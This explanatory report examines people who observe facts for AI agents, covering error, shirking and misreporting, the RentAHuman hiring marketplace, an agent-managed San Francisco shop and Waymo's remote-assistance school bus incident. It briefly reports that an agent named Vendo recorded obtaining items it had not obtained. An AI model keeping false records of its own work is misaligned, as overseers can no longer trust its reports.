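# People as sensors for AI agents: reliability, honesty and skill when humans observe and machines decide

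## What does it mean for a person to be an AI agent's sensor?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions towards a goal. Some agents have to act on facts that no instrument sends them, so they get those facts from people. For example, a remote assistant answers a robotaxi's question about a school bus, or a technician reads a gauge and types in the number. An observer, or "human sensor", is a person whose main task is to tell an automated decision-maker such facts. A report is whatever the observer sends back, whether a word, a reading, a label or a photograph. The principal is the party that the system runs for and that pays the observer.

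There are few direct studies of AI agents that depend on human observers, and all are recent. Most of the ideas needed to think about this arrangement are older and come from robotics, geography, economics and medicine.

### The loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on agents built from the kind of AI that runs chatbots, defines agents by a cycle in which they act, observe the effect and use the feedback to adapt what they do next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines AI agents in general by a similar cycle, so self-driving cars and chess engines also qualify.

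The observing half of the cycle is easy inside a computer but often isn't outside one. Most demonstrations of language-model agents have taken place in software or simulation, as *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026) notes, whereas feedback from a physical process is noisy and partial. *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark for language models in physical environments, lists the tools that acquire observations, such as camera views and laboratory measurements, separately from the tools that execute actions. When an agent calls an observation tool, a person with a phone can supply the observation.

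Suppose an agent dispatches delivery trucks and is about to send one to a loading bay that no camera covers. The loop then runs like this:

1. The agent lacks a fact on which its next action depends: is the bay clear?
2. It picks a person near the bay and sends the question.
3. The person goes and looks, or doesn't.
4. The person sends a report, or nothing comes back.
5. The agent revises the probability it assigns to the bay being clear.
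6. It sends the truck or holds it, and what happens next feeds into the following round.

*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) models this loop mathematically for a robot that loses track of where it is among offices. The model describes each office worker by a location, a cost of interruption, the probability that the worker answers at all (availability) and the probability that an answer is right (accuracy). Asking is one of the robot's possible actions. It changes the robot's information but not its position, so a good plan may take a longer route past people who are likely to answer correctly.

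The robot has to learn those probabilities while it works, without anyone who is always right to learn them from. In a small simulation, it estimated two people's availabilities at 67% and 41%, when the true values were 70% and 40%. The method has a weakness that any such system will share. When nobody answers, a lost robot can't be sure whom it asked, so it counts the missed answer partly against each person it might have asked. Its availability estimate for someone who always answers can therefore fall because a colleague was absent.

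Rosenthal and colleagues also point out a difference between people and sensors. Their model assumes that a person asked the same question ten times will give the same answer each time, so an engineer can't average out the errors as they could with ten readings from a noisy instrument.

### Observing, acting, supervising and deciding

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that automation can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. People usually picture machines doing the early parts of this work and a person making the decision. A person who serves as an AI agent's sensor instead acquires information for a machine that decides.

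A person who acts as an agent's sensor observes for it, which is a different job from carrying out its actions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes agents that hire human "taskers" through online marketplaces to drive cars or move objects. After a tasker moves a box, the agent may still need somebody to confirm that it has moved. One person can do both jobs, as when a courier leaves a parcel and photographs the doorstep, but the photograph is then a report on the courier's own work, which makes it harder to rely on.

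A supervisor watches the agent and can stop or redirect it. The office workers in the robot study could tell the robot where it was, but they couldn't stop it or tell it which way to go. An observer may not even know how the agent will use the answer.

An observer who answers an agent's question has no further say in the decision, unlike a doctor using a diagnostic program, who makes the decision and can set the program's output aside. In practice, the observer can sometimes still control the decision through the answer. If the agent sends a truck whenever the answer is "yes", an observer who has noticed the pattern can send trucks by saying "yes".

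The economist Jacob Marschak already described the general scheme in *Efficient Choice of Information Services* (1968). In his chain of inquiring, communicating and deciding, a manager could buy instruments or hire people for each link. The manager chooses only which services to use and at what cost, without deciding individual cases, and so is in the principal's position.

### Evidence and judgement

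Reports differ in how much the observer has interpreted what they saw. A photograph of the loading bay is raw evidence that the agent, or an auditor a week later, can examine and interpret differently. A reply of "no" gives only the observer's judgement, which is quick to send and easy to act on but leaves no evidence to re-examine.

Marschak called an inquiry noisy if the same situation can produce different answers, and coarse if situations that call for different actions produce the same answer. The answer "not clear" is coarse because it covers both a van that will leave in two minutes and a collapsed roof. A photograph preserves more of the difference, but the agent has to interpret it, and it shows only what the observer chose to photograph.

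### From volunteers to paid observers

The idea of people as sensors developed alongside the mobile phone and the web. Burke, Estrin and colleagues (2006), in *Participatory Sensing*, proposed using ordinary phones as a network for residents to gather local data, for example by counting the diesel trucks that pass through a neighbourhood. They assigned collecting and checking the data to different people. They also wanted the network itself to stamp each entry with a time and place, and the phone to display a question immediately if an entry looked odd, such as "Did you really just see 40 diesel trucks go by in five minutes?"

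The best-known version of this idea comes from the geographer Michael Goodchild. His 2007 paper *Citizens as Sensors* describes three kinds of sensor network: fixed instruments, instruments carried by people, vehicles or animals, and humans themselves, more than six billion of them, who can interpret what they sense. Goodchild was thinking mostly of volunteers who drew maps for sites such as OpenStreetMap, and he expected that people would try to sabotage those maps once users relied on them.

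Goodchild's (2007) editorial *Citizens as Voluntary Sensors* also mentions a case much closer to the AI agent's. Companies that made digital street maps had for years paid local people part-time to report new streets and changed names. Goodchild wrote that the employment contract assured the quality of their reports. That seems too optimistic, because a contract assures quality only so far as the employer can tell good work from bad.

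Computer scientists then asked how much truth they could recover from a crowd of unknown reliability. In *Using Humans as Sensors*, Wang, Amin and colleagues collected tens of thousands of Twitter messages about where New Yorkers could buy petrol around the time of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Fewer than half of the original observations were true, but over 90% of the messages their algorithm ranked as most credible were. Hearsay caused much of the difficulty, because people repeat what others told them as if they had seen it themselves, which makes one mistake look like many separate reports. The result is encouraging for a large, mostly honest crowd, but it provides little evidence about an agent that asks one paid person one question. The study also left collusion and fake accounts for later work.

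### Hidden effort and hidden information

Whoever pays for an observation usually can't watch it being made. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and Arrow (1984) divided it in two in *The Economics of Agency*.

One part is hidden action, typically effort. The hired party decides how hard to work, and the payer sees only the result. Effort influences the result but doesn't fully determine it, so the payer can't work out one from the other. Arrow's example is a physician, whose diligence the patient can't check. The other part is hidden information. The hired party has observed something the payer hasn't, and the payer can't tell whether they have used it in the payer's interest. Arrow's example is a planned economy in which factory managers know how much they could produce and have reason to understate it, because a low target is easier to meet.

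An observer presents both problems. Walking to the loading bay is hidden effort, and what the observer saw there is hidden information. The outcome is a poor check on either, because if the bay is clear half the time, an observer who never goes to look will still be right about half the time.

This doesn't mean that everyone cheats. Arrow noted that doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers, and he thought professional ethics and reputation provided much of the incentive that came from money in his models. It is less clear whether they motivate a stranger who answers questions through an app as strongly.

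The word "agent" has several meanings in this literature. Economists use it for the hired party. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) follows that usage and gives the hired role to an AI, while *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses "human agents" for people who correct an AI assistant's output. Below, "agent" always means the software, and "observer" means the hired person.

### Four ways a report loses value

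An error occurs when the observer looks and means well but gets it wrong. Shirking means reporting without looking, or without looking enough, and is possible because effort is hidden. It also includes passing off a colleague's word as one's own observation. Misreporting means reporting something other than what one observed, in order to affect the decision or one's pay, and is possible because information is hidden. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of use after a machine takes over part of the work. A deskilled observer may still look carefully and answer honestly, but sees less.

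The agent can't tell from a single wrong "yes" which of these causes produced it. The damage differs by cause, though, and a measure from medical testing lets us compare it.

### What a "yes" is worth

The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more probable the report is if the thing reported is true than if it is false. Doctors use this ratio to describe tests because it is largely independent of how common the disease is, as *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for a brain disorder, explains. *Exploitation of Physical Constraints for Reliable Social Sensing* uses the same two probabilities for human sources, the probability that a source reports something when it is true and the probability that the source reports it when it is false. It counts only what the source was in a position to witness, so silence from someone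 who was never there is not treated as evidence.

The odds that something is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Multiplying the odds before a report by the report's likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, gives this rule and extends it to a series of tests by multiplying by each test's ratio in turn.

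Suppose an observer says "yes, clear" 95% of the time when the bay is clear and 5% of the time when it is blocked. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If the bay is clear half the time, a "yes" raises the odds that it is clear from 1:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%. A "no" has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19 and lowers the odds to 1:19. These figures already include honest error; without it, the ratio for a "yes" would have no upper limit.

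Now let the observer shirk, tossing a coin in 20% of cases and looking properly in the rest:

- "yes" when clear: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86
- "yes" when blocked: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

The ratio falls to 0.86 / 0.14, about 6.1. Skipping one look in five cuts it by two thirds, mainly because false reports of "clear" were so rare that a few careless ones nearly triple their rate.

Suppose instead that the observer wants trucks to come and says "yes" in 20% of cases regardless of what is there:

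- "yes" when clear: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96
- "yes" when blocked: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24

A "yes" now has a likelihood ratio of only 4. The ratio for a "no" is still 1/19 (0.04 / 0.76), because this observer says "no" only when reporting as before. The same figures would fit a lazy observer who habitually taps "yes".

Finally, suppose the observer is less skilled and says "yes" in 85% of true cases and 15% of false ones. The ratio is 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7.

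| Observer | "Yes" if clear | "Yes" if blocked | Ratio of a "yes" | Ratio of a "no" | Chance of a clear bay after "yes", from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 5% | 19 | 1/19 | 95% |
| Tosses a coin in 20% of cases | 86% | 14% | 6.1 | 1/6.1 | 86% |
| Always says "yes" in 20% of cases | 96% | 24% | 4 | 1/19 | 80% |
| Has lost skill | 85% | 15% | 5.7 | 1/5.7 | 85% |

The coin-tosser and the deskilled observer have almost the same rates, so even a principal who later learned the truth about every bay could hardly tell laziness from lost skill by the rates alone. An audit that checked only clear bays would rank the observer who always says "yes" in a fifth of cases above the careful one.

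### When a report can change the decision

A report is useful to an agent only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. Marschak illustrated this with a forecaster who offers, for $1,000, to tell a buyer either whether it will rain a year from now or whether the buyer's entire savings will become worthless. Each event has a 50% chance, so the two forecasts carry the same amount of information in the engineer's sense, but no buyer would value them equally.

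Medicine has a working version of the idea. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the patient's probability is below the lower threshold, test if it is between the two, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one.

Suppose that at the loading bay a truck that gets in is worth 1, a truck stuck at a blocked bay is worth −9, and holding the truck is worth 0. The agent should then send the truck only if the bay is more than 90% likely to be clear, that is, if the odds are better than 9 to 1. Starting from even odds, a "yes" needs a ratio above 9 to justify sending. Only the careful observer, with a ratio of 19, meets this threshold. The impaired observers' ratios are 6.1, 4 and 5.7, so with any of them the agent should hold the truck whatever the answer, and the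 principal might as well save the fee. If a stuck truck were worth −2 instead, a "yes" from any observer in the table would be enough to send the truck.

That should happen if the agent has the right ratios. If it goes on treating every "yes" as worth 19, the results get worse. The careful observer brings in an average of 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 9 = 0.25 per question. By the same sum, the coin-tosser brings in −0.20, the deskilled observer −0.25 and the one who always says "yes" in a fifth of cases −0.60. If the agent never asked and never sent a truck, it would get 0.

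A second observer can partly fix this. Two independent "yes" answers from coin-tossers of this kind have a combined ratio of about 6.1 × 6.1, or roughly 38, which is well above the threshold. If one observer only repeated the other's answer, the combined ratio stays at 6.1.

Rosenthal and colleagues' robot simulation has the same kind of thresholds. After its first move, the robot has a 75% chance of being in the likelier of two places. The right next move earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and getting an answer from a person deducts 1. Acting on the likelier place earns 5 points on average, and a perfectly accurate answer raises that to 9 after the deduction. If people always answer, and a wrong answer names the other place, asking raises the average score only when they are right more than 80% of the time. If they are right 75% of the time or less, the robot does no better by following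 the answer than by ignoring it, even without the deduction.

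## Where do AI agents already rely on people to observe for them?

The loading bay is an invented example, but since February 2026 an AI agent has been able to hire a stranger to go and look at something once, through a website called RentAHuman. Two months later, a shop opened in San Francisco with an agent as its manager, and that agent depends on the same few employees every day. Both operations are small, and it is hard to tell how much the agents decide by themselves.

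### Hiring an observer through software

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). People looking for work list their location, skills and hourly rate. Once a developer connects an agent to the site, the agent can search these profiles much as it would query a database.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) mentions a typical small task, which is to check whether a shop address really exists. An agent could get that done as follows:

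1. It searches for people near the address and messages one of them, or it posts a public listing, which the site calls a bounty.
2. A listing needs a title, a description and a price. The posting command that OpenSkillIndex documents also has optional fields for location, deadline and skills, and it lets one listing seek up to 500 people.
3. People apply, and the agent accepts or rejects each application with another command.
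4. The site holds the payment in escrow, meaning that it keeps the money until somebody approves the work.
5. The worker visits the address and sends back proof, usually a photograph.
6. The agent, or the person who runs it, reviews the proof and releases the money.

A person can take over from the agent at several points. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, humans as well as agents write the requests, and RentAHuman's home page invites customers to pick a worker themselves or let their agent do it.

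When an agent does handle the last step, it has to judge the report from what the worker sent. It hired the worker because it couldn't see the address itself, so it usually has nothing of its own to compare the photograph with.

Escrow protects workers less than it seems to. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) tested one task. One of them applied, followed an Instagram page as the listing asked, and submitted a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar also found that 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no places filled, and they suspect that many requesters take the work and disappear. This is possible, but a requester who gave up and closed the listing would leave the same record.

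### Many profiles, few listings

RentAHuman has far more people willing to work than tasks for them to do. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch, according to Mehta and Deshkumar. Becher put the number at more than 590,000 in March, and JURIST at more than 776,000 in July. The company's undated home page gives more than 787,000.

All of these figures come from the company. Listing a profile is free, and some people sign up just to see what is there. The lawyer who wrote JURIST's article signed up mostly out of curiosity.

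Demand is harder to count. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February, when the site's home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties". The home page figure seems to be a count of places, not listings. One listing can have hundreds of places, and the 303 listings have 12,049 in total. With 539,000 profiles, that makes about 45 people for each place, or nearly 1,800 for each listing. The 11,300 active bounties that Becher reported in March are probably places too.

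Requesters had filled very few of the places, though the study's figures conflict. The share filled is 0.8% in one table, but the text gives 295 filled places, which would be 2.4%. The text also gives 97.4% as the share of listings at least partly filled, which doesn't fit its own count of 168 listings still open and 50 cancelled. The total number of applications appears as both 50,953 and 29,953. Whichever figures are correct, applicants outnumbered the people hired by at least a hundred to one.

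Tani said more than 5,500 jobs had been completed by March. That figure can't be checked against the public listings alone, because agents can also hire people by direct message.

By the end of May the number of visible listings had more than tripled. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, retrieved 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of them, more than half. Of the 981 listings, 779 were tasks, including cancelled ones, and the rest were advertisements, offers of services and other entries that didn't ask anyone to do anything. Some searches failed, so the true number of tasks was probably somewhat higher.

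RentAHuman's rival sites had almost no listings. Human Pages supplied the one remaining listing, and GoHireHumans had none. When YeckehZaare looked again in August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

Because of this imbalance, would-be observers mostly wait. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents* reports that the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services at $5 an hour and no agent contacted him.

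### What the listings ask people to observe

Only part of this work is observation, and neither study counts it separately. In February, 91.7% of the listings allowed remote work, which suggests that few required anyone to go and look at anything. But in May, YeckehZaare's coders found that 48.5% of tasks called for action in the physical world. The listings had changed in between, but the figures probably also differ because the first comes from a setting attached to each listing and the second from people who read the descriptions.

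The closest category to observation is "research fieldwork", which covers roughly 80 of the 779 tasks by YeckehZaare's percentages. Other categories may also contain observation work, since the company advertises storefront inspections and has handled requests for photographs taken inside shops, according to *RentAHuman*, a profile by Y Combinator, which invested in the company. The median price in February was $25 per worker, and more than a third of listings offered less than $10.

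One group of listings in the February data used people purely as sensors. In seven listings, an account called GroundAssist asked workers to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and confirm its opening hours. Workers had to send the number dialled, the time of the call and the opening hours to a web address, where software could process the answer without anyone reading it.

At least one such address was 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign of automation, and they are probably right. But a worker who followed that link would have reached only their own computer, so the report would never have arrived. The requester's software might then have recorded a missing answer and counted it against the worker, much as Rosenthal and colleagues' robot, when it was lost, lowered its estimate of someone who had never failed to answer.

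### Was it an agent that asked?

Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of their 303 listings (32.7%) to what they call programmatic channels, meaning that software submitted the listing directly instead of someone filling in a form on the website. The site's server gives each requester an identifier based on how they connected. Based on these identifiers, 47 listings came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and 52 through keys to the site's general programming interface. The other 204 came through the website.

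The identifiers don't show that agents posted a third of the listings. A person can write a short script that posts listings with a key, and someone using an AI assistant over MCP may dictate the listing and approve it before the assistant sends it.

The estimate may also miss some agents, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call 32.7% a lower bound on programmatic posting. The share of posting by autonomous agents could be higher or much lower than that.

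The busiest MCP account showed further signs of automation. It posted 20 listings, with a median gap of 28 seconds, under three display names, one of which was "Claude". Nobody writes listings by hand that fast. A person could still have posted them using prepared text and a simple program, so the timing is evidence of software but only weak evidence of an agent that chose what to ask.

The site's own label for requesters doesn't settle the matter either. In February it was "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. By late May the labels were more varied, and 72 of the 779 tasks had one linking the requester to an agent or bot. Requesters or the platform assign these labels, and nobody has verified them. The 72 tasks came from only 20 display names, and half were posted under a single name.

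About 75% of these tasks called for physical action, compared with 45% of those with a human label, and 42% were research fieldwork, compared with 8%. We would expect this if agents mostly buy what they can't do themselves. But there were so few requesters that one customer's project could produce much of the difference, and YeckehZaare treats it as a hypothesis for a new study to test.

Reporters have found people behind some of the supposed agents. According to Becher, Rogers complained that founders were micromanaging bots they presented as autonomous, to promote their own start-ups. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends replication on other platforms and over time before generalising from the early RentAHuman data. For now, the market shows that software can buy an observation from a person, but it offers much less evidence of how often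 an agent decides to do so.

### A shop with an agent as its manager

An AI agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, manages Andon Market in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, leased the site for three years. It gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and interviewed job applicants by phone. The shop opened on 1 April 2026, according to Pirate Wires.

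The AI agent Luna perceives the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Customers talk to it on a wired telephone. It learns everything else from its staff, who also do all the physical work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported two full-time employees in June, and Pirate Wires reported that three people had been hired by the time Luna first recommended firing someone. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so they don't depend on the agent for their wages the way a RentAHuman worker may.

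Staff at a sister café in Stockholm told Mona, the agent running it, about a problem it had missed. Mona had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and the staff said they couldn't cook them. When Mona suggested the high-speed oven, they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes this from Andon Labs' own account.

The human reports here were accurate, and at least the second was useful, but they came too late to save the money. The agent had placed the order before asking anyone what equipment the kitchen had. An agent has to identify a missing fact before it can send someone to check it.

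In San Francisco the problem was the opposite, because the people in the shop had all the facts but no authority to act on them. John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy something in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't accept cash, a card or any other payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then exchanged emails for about two weeks to get two mugs, which arrived broken.

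### Information the agent had and did not use

In August 2026 Andon Labs reported that Luna had recommended dismissing an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. News reports presented this as the first time an AI had fired someone. As a case about observation, it is more interesting for how long the agent took to act on the information it had.

Luna had written an attendance policy under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. TechFeed also reports that Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass, and that the employee, working alone, once opened the shop 68 minutes late. These details are second-hand, and TechFeed gets the year of the shop's opening wrong, so they deserve some caution, though the count of 17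 in 23 appears in several reports.

The Next Web reports that Luna responded to the problem over several months with warnings and extra training, but lost track of its own policy and took no contractual action. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit.

Even then, Luna at first proposed only a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that it agreed to dismissal after a member of Andon's staff told it about the earlier warnings and prompted it further. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

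The agent did not connect a series of separate late arrivals with a rule it had written months before until a person put the two side by side. In the terms that Parasuraman and colleagues used for automation, the system had acquired the information but failed to analyse it, so a more careful observer would not have helped much.

That also makes it hard to say who decided. The person who prompted Luna chose which facts to bring up and when, and kept prompting after the first answer. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. But we can learn little from a single case with this much human steering about what Luna would have done by itself, except that it had let the matter go on for months.

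Andon's agents have also created false information without any human error. Before a conference in June, about 25 Fortune journalists sent another of the company's agents, Vendo, many purchasing requests at once. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't. Anyone tracing false information in such a system would have to check the agent's own notes as well as what people told it.

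### What cameras and robots are taking over

At Andon Market, cameras already do some of the watching that a manager would otherwise do in person or leave to staff. They work well for things that happen in view and need no handling, but they are little use for finding out whether an oven can cook an egg. Petersson joked at the Fortune conference that "there's no API for a coffee maker," and much of the equipment in a shop or café has no connection through which an agent could read its state.

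Petersson nevertheless expects people to become unnecessary in stages. He roughly estimates that an AI can already run a vending-machine business, could replace the people in a company like Walmart in about two years, and could do the same in health care in about five. His company's own shop gives reason to doubt this timeline. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the shop had not made a profit by August, and SFGATE found no customers and mounting losses when it visited in September. A vending machine is also the easiest case for an agent without observers, because it is a closed box that sells a short list of goods.

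Some people who now work for agents are helping to build machines that could replace them. RentAHuman collects data for AI and robotics companies, and the past jobs listed on its Y Combinator profile include recording household chores to train robots.

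## How often do honest observers get it wrong?

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a person a question about it. The person answered wrongly, and the robotaxi drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Nothing on the public record suggests that the person lied or failed to look, so it is reasonable to treat the error as honest, though investigators could still find otherwise.

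The fullest account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It gives this order of events:

1. The bus, heading west, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. The robotaxi, which was empty and heading east, was the first vehicle to stop for it.
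3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The robotaxi sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time on the robotaxi's side of the street.
6. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The robotaxi drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

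It was light, clear and dry that morning. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report leaves out what the assistant could see on the screen, how long they took to answer and why they answered "No". In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

It also isn't certain that the wrong answer caused the robotaxi to set off. The car had already stopped when it sent the question, so with no answer it might have stayed put. But Waymo's cars had a history of setting off too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a defect that made cars stop for a school bus and then proceed before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. Waymo said a software update had fixed this in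 November 2025, two months before the incident.

The violations continued, and the NTSB began investigating another one in Austin on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). On 9 November NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents came after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026), but a citation needs a witness. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on somebody seeing a robotaxi commit a violation.

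Waymo and its critics disagree about whether its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. The company said its November update made them better, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its safety chief told a local station that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (quoted in Education Week, 2026). Koopman roughly calculated that they were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. People set a low standard, with an estimated 39.3 million illegal passes in a year, according to a survey cited in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

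All of these figures measure how often the car breaks the law, not how often the assistant is wrong. If some violations follow from an assistant's wrong answers, violations would still recur even if a software fix worked perfectly. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, but it is unclear how many involved a remote assistant. The public knows of one mistake by an assistant but not how many questions assistants have answered, so their error rate can't be calculated.

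### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles call on remote assistants. All seven refused to tell him, according to his office's investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Their replies do describe the working conditions. At the trucking company Aurora, assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla told Senator Markey that its assistants do about 7.5 hours of active work per shift and that team leads audit randomly chosen cases. Waymo gave him sample shifts of nine hours and said it measures assistants on correctness and handling time. These two measures can conflict, because a second look can improve correctness but adds handling time.

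Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, or about 34 rides per assistant per hour. Whether this is a heavy load depends on how many rides produce a question, which nobody outside the company knows. If one ride in ten did, each assistant would get about one question every 18 minutes. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before anyone answers.

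Waymo checks a sample of its assistants' answers for correctness, so it must have some estimate of their error rate, but it hasn't published one. An audit it commissioned from the certification company TÜV SÜD covered training, procedures and conformity with an industry standard on remote assistance, but Waymo's account of it includes no accuracy figure.

Markey's staff also raised two possible explanations for the wrong answer in Austin. The assistant might not have held a US driving licence, or might have seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Neither looks very likely. Waymo employs assistants without US licences in the Philippines, but this one was in Michigan. The typical one-way delay from Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a bus is standing still with its arms out, although a much longer interruption could matter.

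### Bad advice and false facts

All seven companies assured Markey that a vehicle will ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant. Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. It does, but more for some kinds of report than for others.

Waymo gives the example of an assistant who suggests a path around an obstacle. The car detects a cyclist about to enter that path and waits, because it has its own evidence against the suggestion. When the car instead asks whether a bus has its signals on, it depends more on the observer because its own sensors have left the answer in doubt, and for the same reason it has much less evidence for catching a wrong answer.

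The car can require more evidence before it acts. Suppose it starts with even odds that the signals are on, and the assistant is as good as the careful observer at the loading bay, whose "no" had a likelihood ratio of 1/19. After a "no", the chance that the signals are on is still 5%. If the car should pass only when that chance is below 1%, because a child may be crossing, one "no" isn't enough, even from a careful person. Two independent ones would be enough, since they lower the odds to 1 to 361. The car could also wait, because a school bus folds its arms and drives off when the children are aboard, and a minute's delay hardly matters when the robotaxi is empty.

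### What a yes or no leaves out

The question in Austin combined two conditions, that the vehicle was a school bus and that its signals were active. "No" is the correct answer if either is false, and an assistant who couldn't see the lights might also have chosen it. In Marschak's terms, "no" is a coarse answer because it covers a delivery van, a parked school bus and a poor camera angle, which call for different actions. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as an option, would have given the car more information.

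A yes-or-no answer also discards how sure the observer was. Suppose an assistant has a good view in 80% of cases and is then right 99% of the time, and has a poor view in the other 20% and is right 70% of the time. Overall, the assistant is right 93.2% of the time. Starting from even odds, the car's estimate of the chance that the signals are on would be:

| Answer | Chance that the signals are on |
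|---|---|
| "No", with no indication of certainty | 6.8% |
| "No, and I can see clearly" | 1% |
| "No, but my view is poor" | 30% |

A car that passes only when the chance of error is below 2% could never act on the bare "no". With the fuller answers, it could pass in the four out of five cases where the view was good. A car with a 10% limit would act on every bare "no", including those with a 30% chance of being wrong.

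This assumes that people know when they are unsure. *Optimally Interacting Minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) found that they often do. Pairs of volunteers watched two brief displays and judged which one contained a slightly brighter patch. When they disagreed, they could talk it over before making a joint decision. Partners who were about equally good at the task did better together than the better one did alone, and the results fitted a model in which they shared how confident each of them was. The advantage disappeared when the partners could not talk. Pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better member, apparently because the weaker partner's confidence carried too much weight. An AI agent that collects confidence ratings would therefore have to learn how far to trust each person's.

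### Rare things are easier to miss

Observers also make more mistakes when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like screening luggage at an airport. With the task otherwise unchanged, volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

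Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suggested that people miss rare targets more often because they get into a rhythm after answering "no" a hundred times in a row, and may press the key before they have finished looking. When volunteers could take back their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group used harder pictures in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009), and many misses remained even though volunteers could correct themselves. An "undo" button is easy to add and worth having, but it seems to catch mistaken key presses better than it catches targets people failed to see.

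Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

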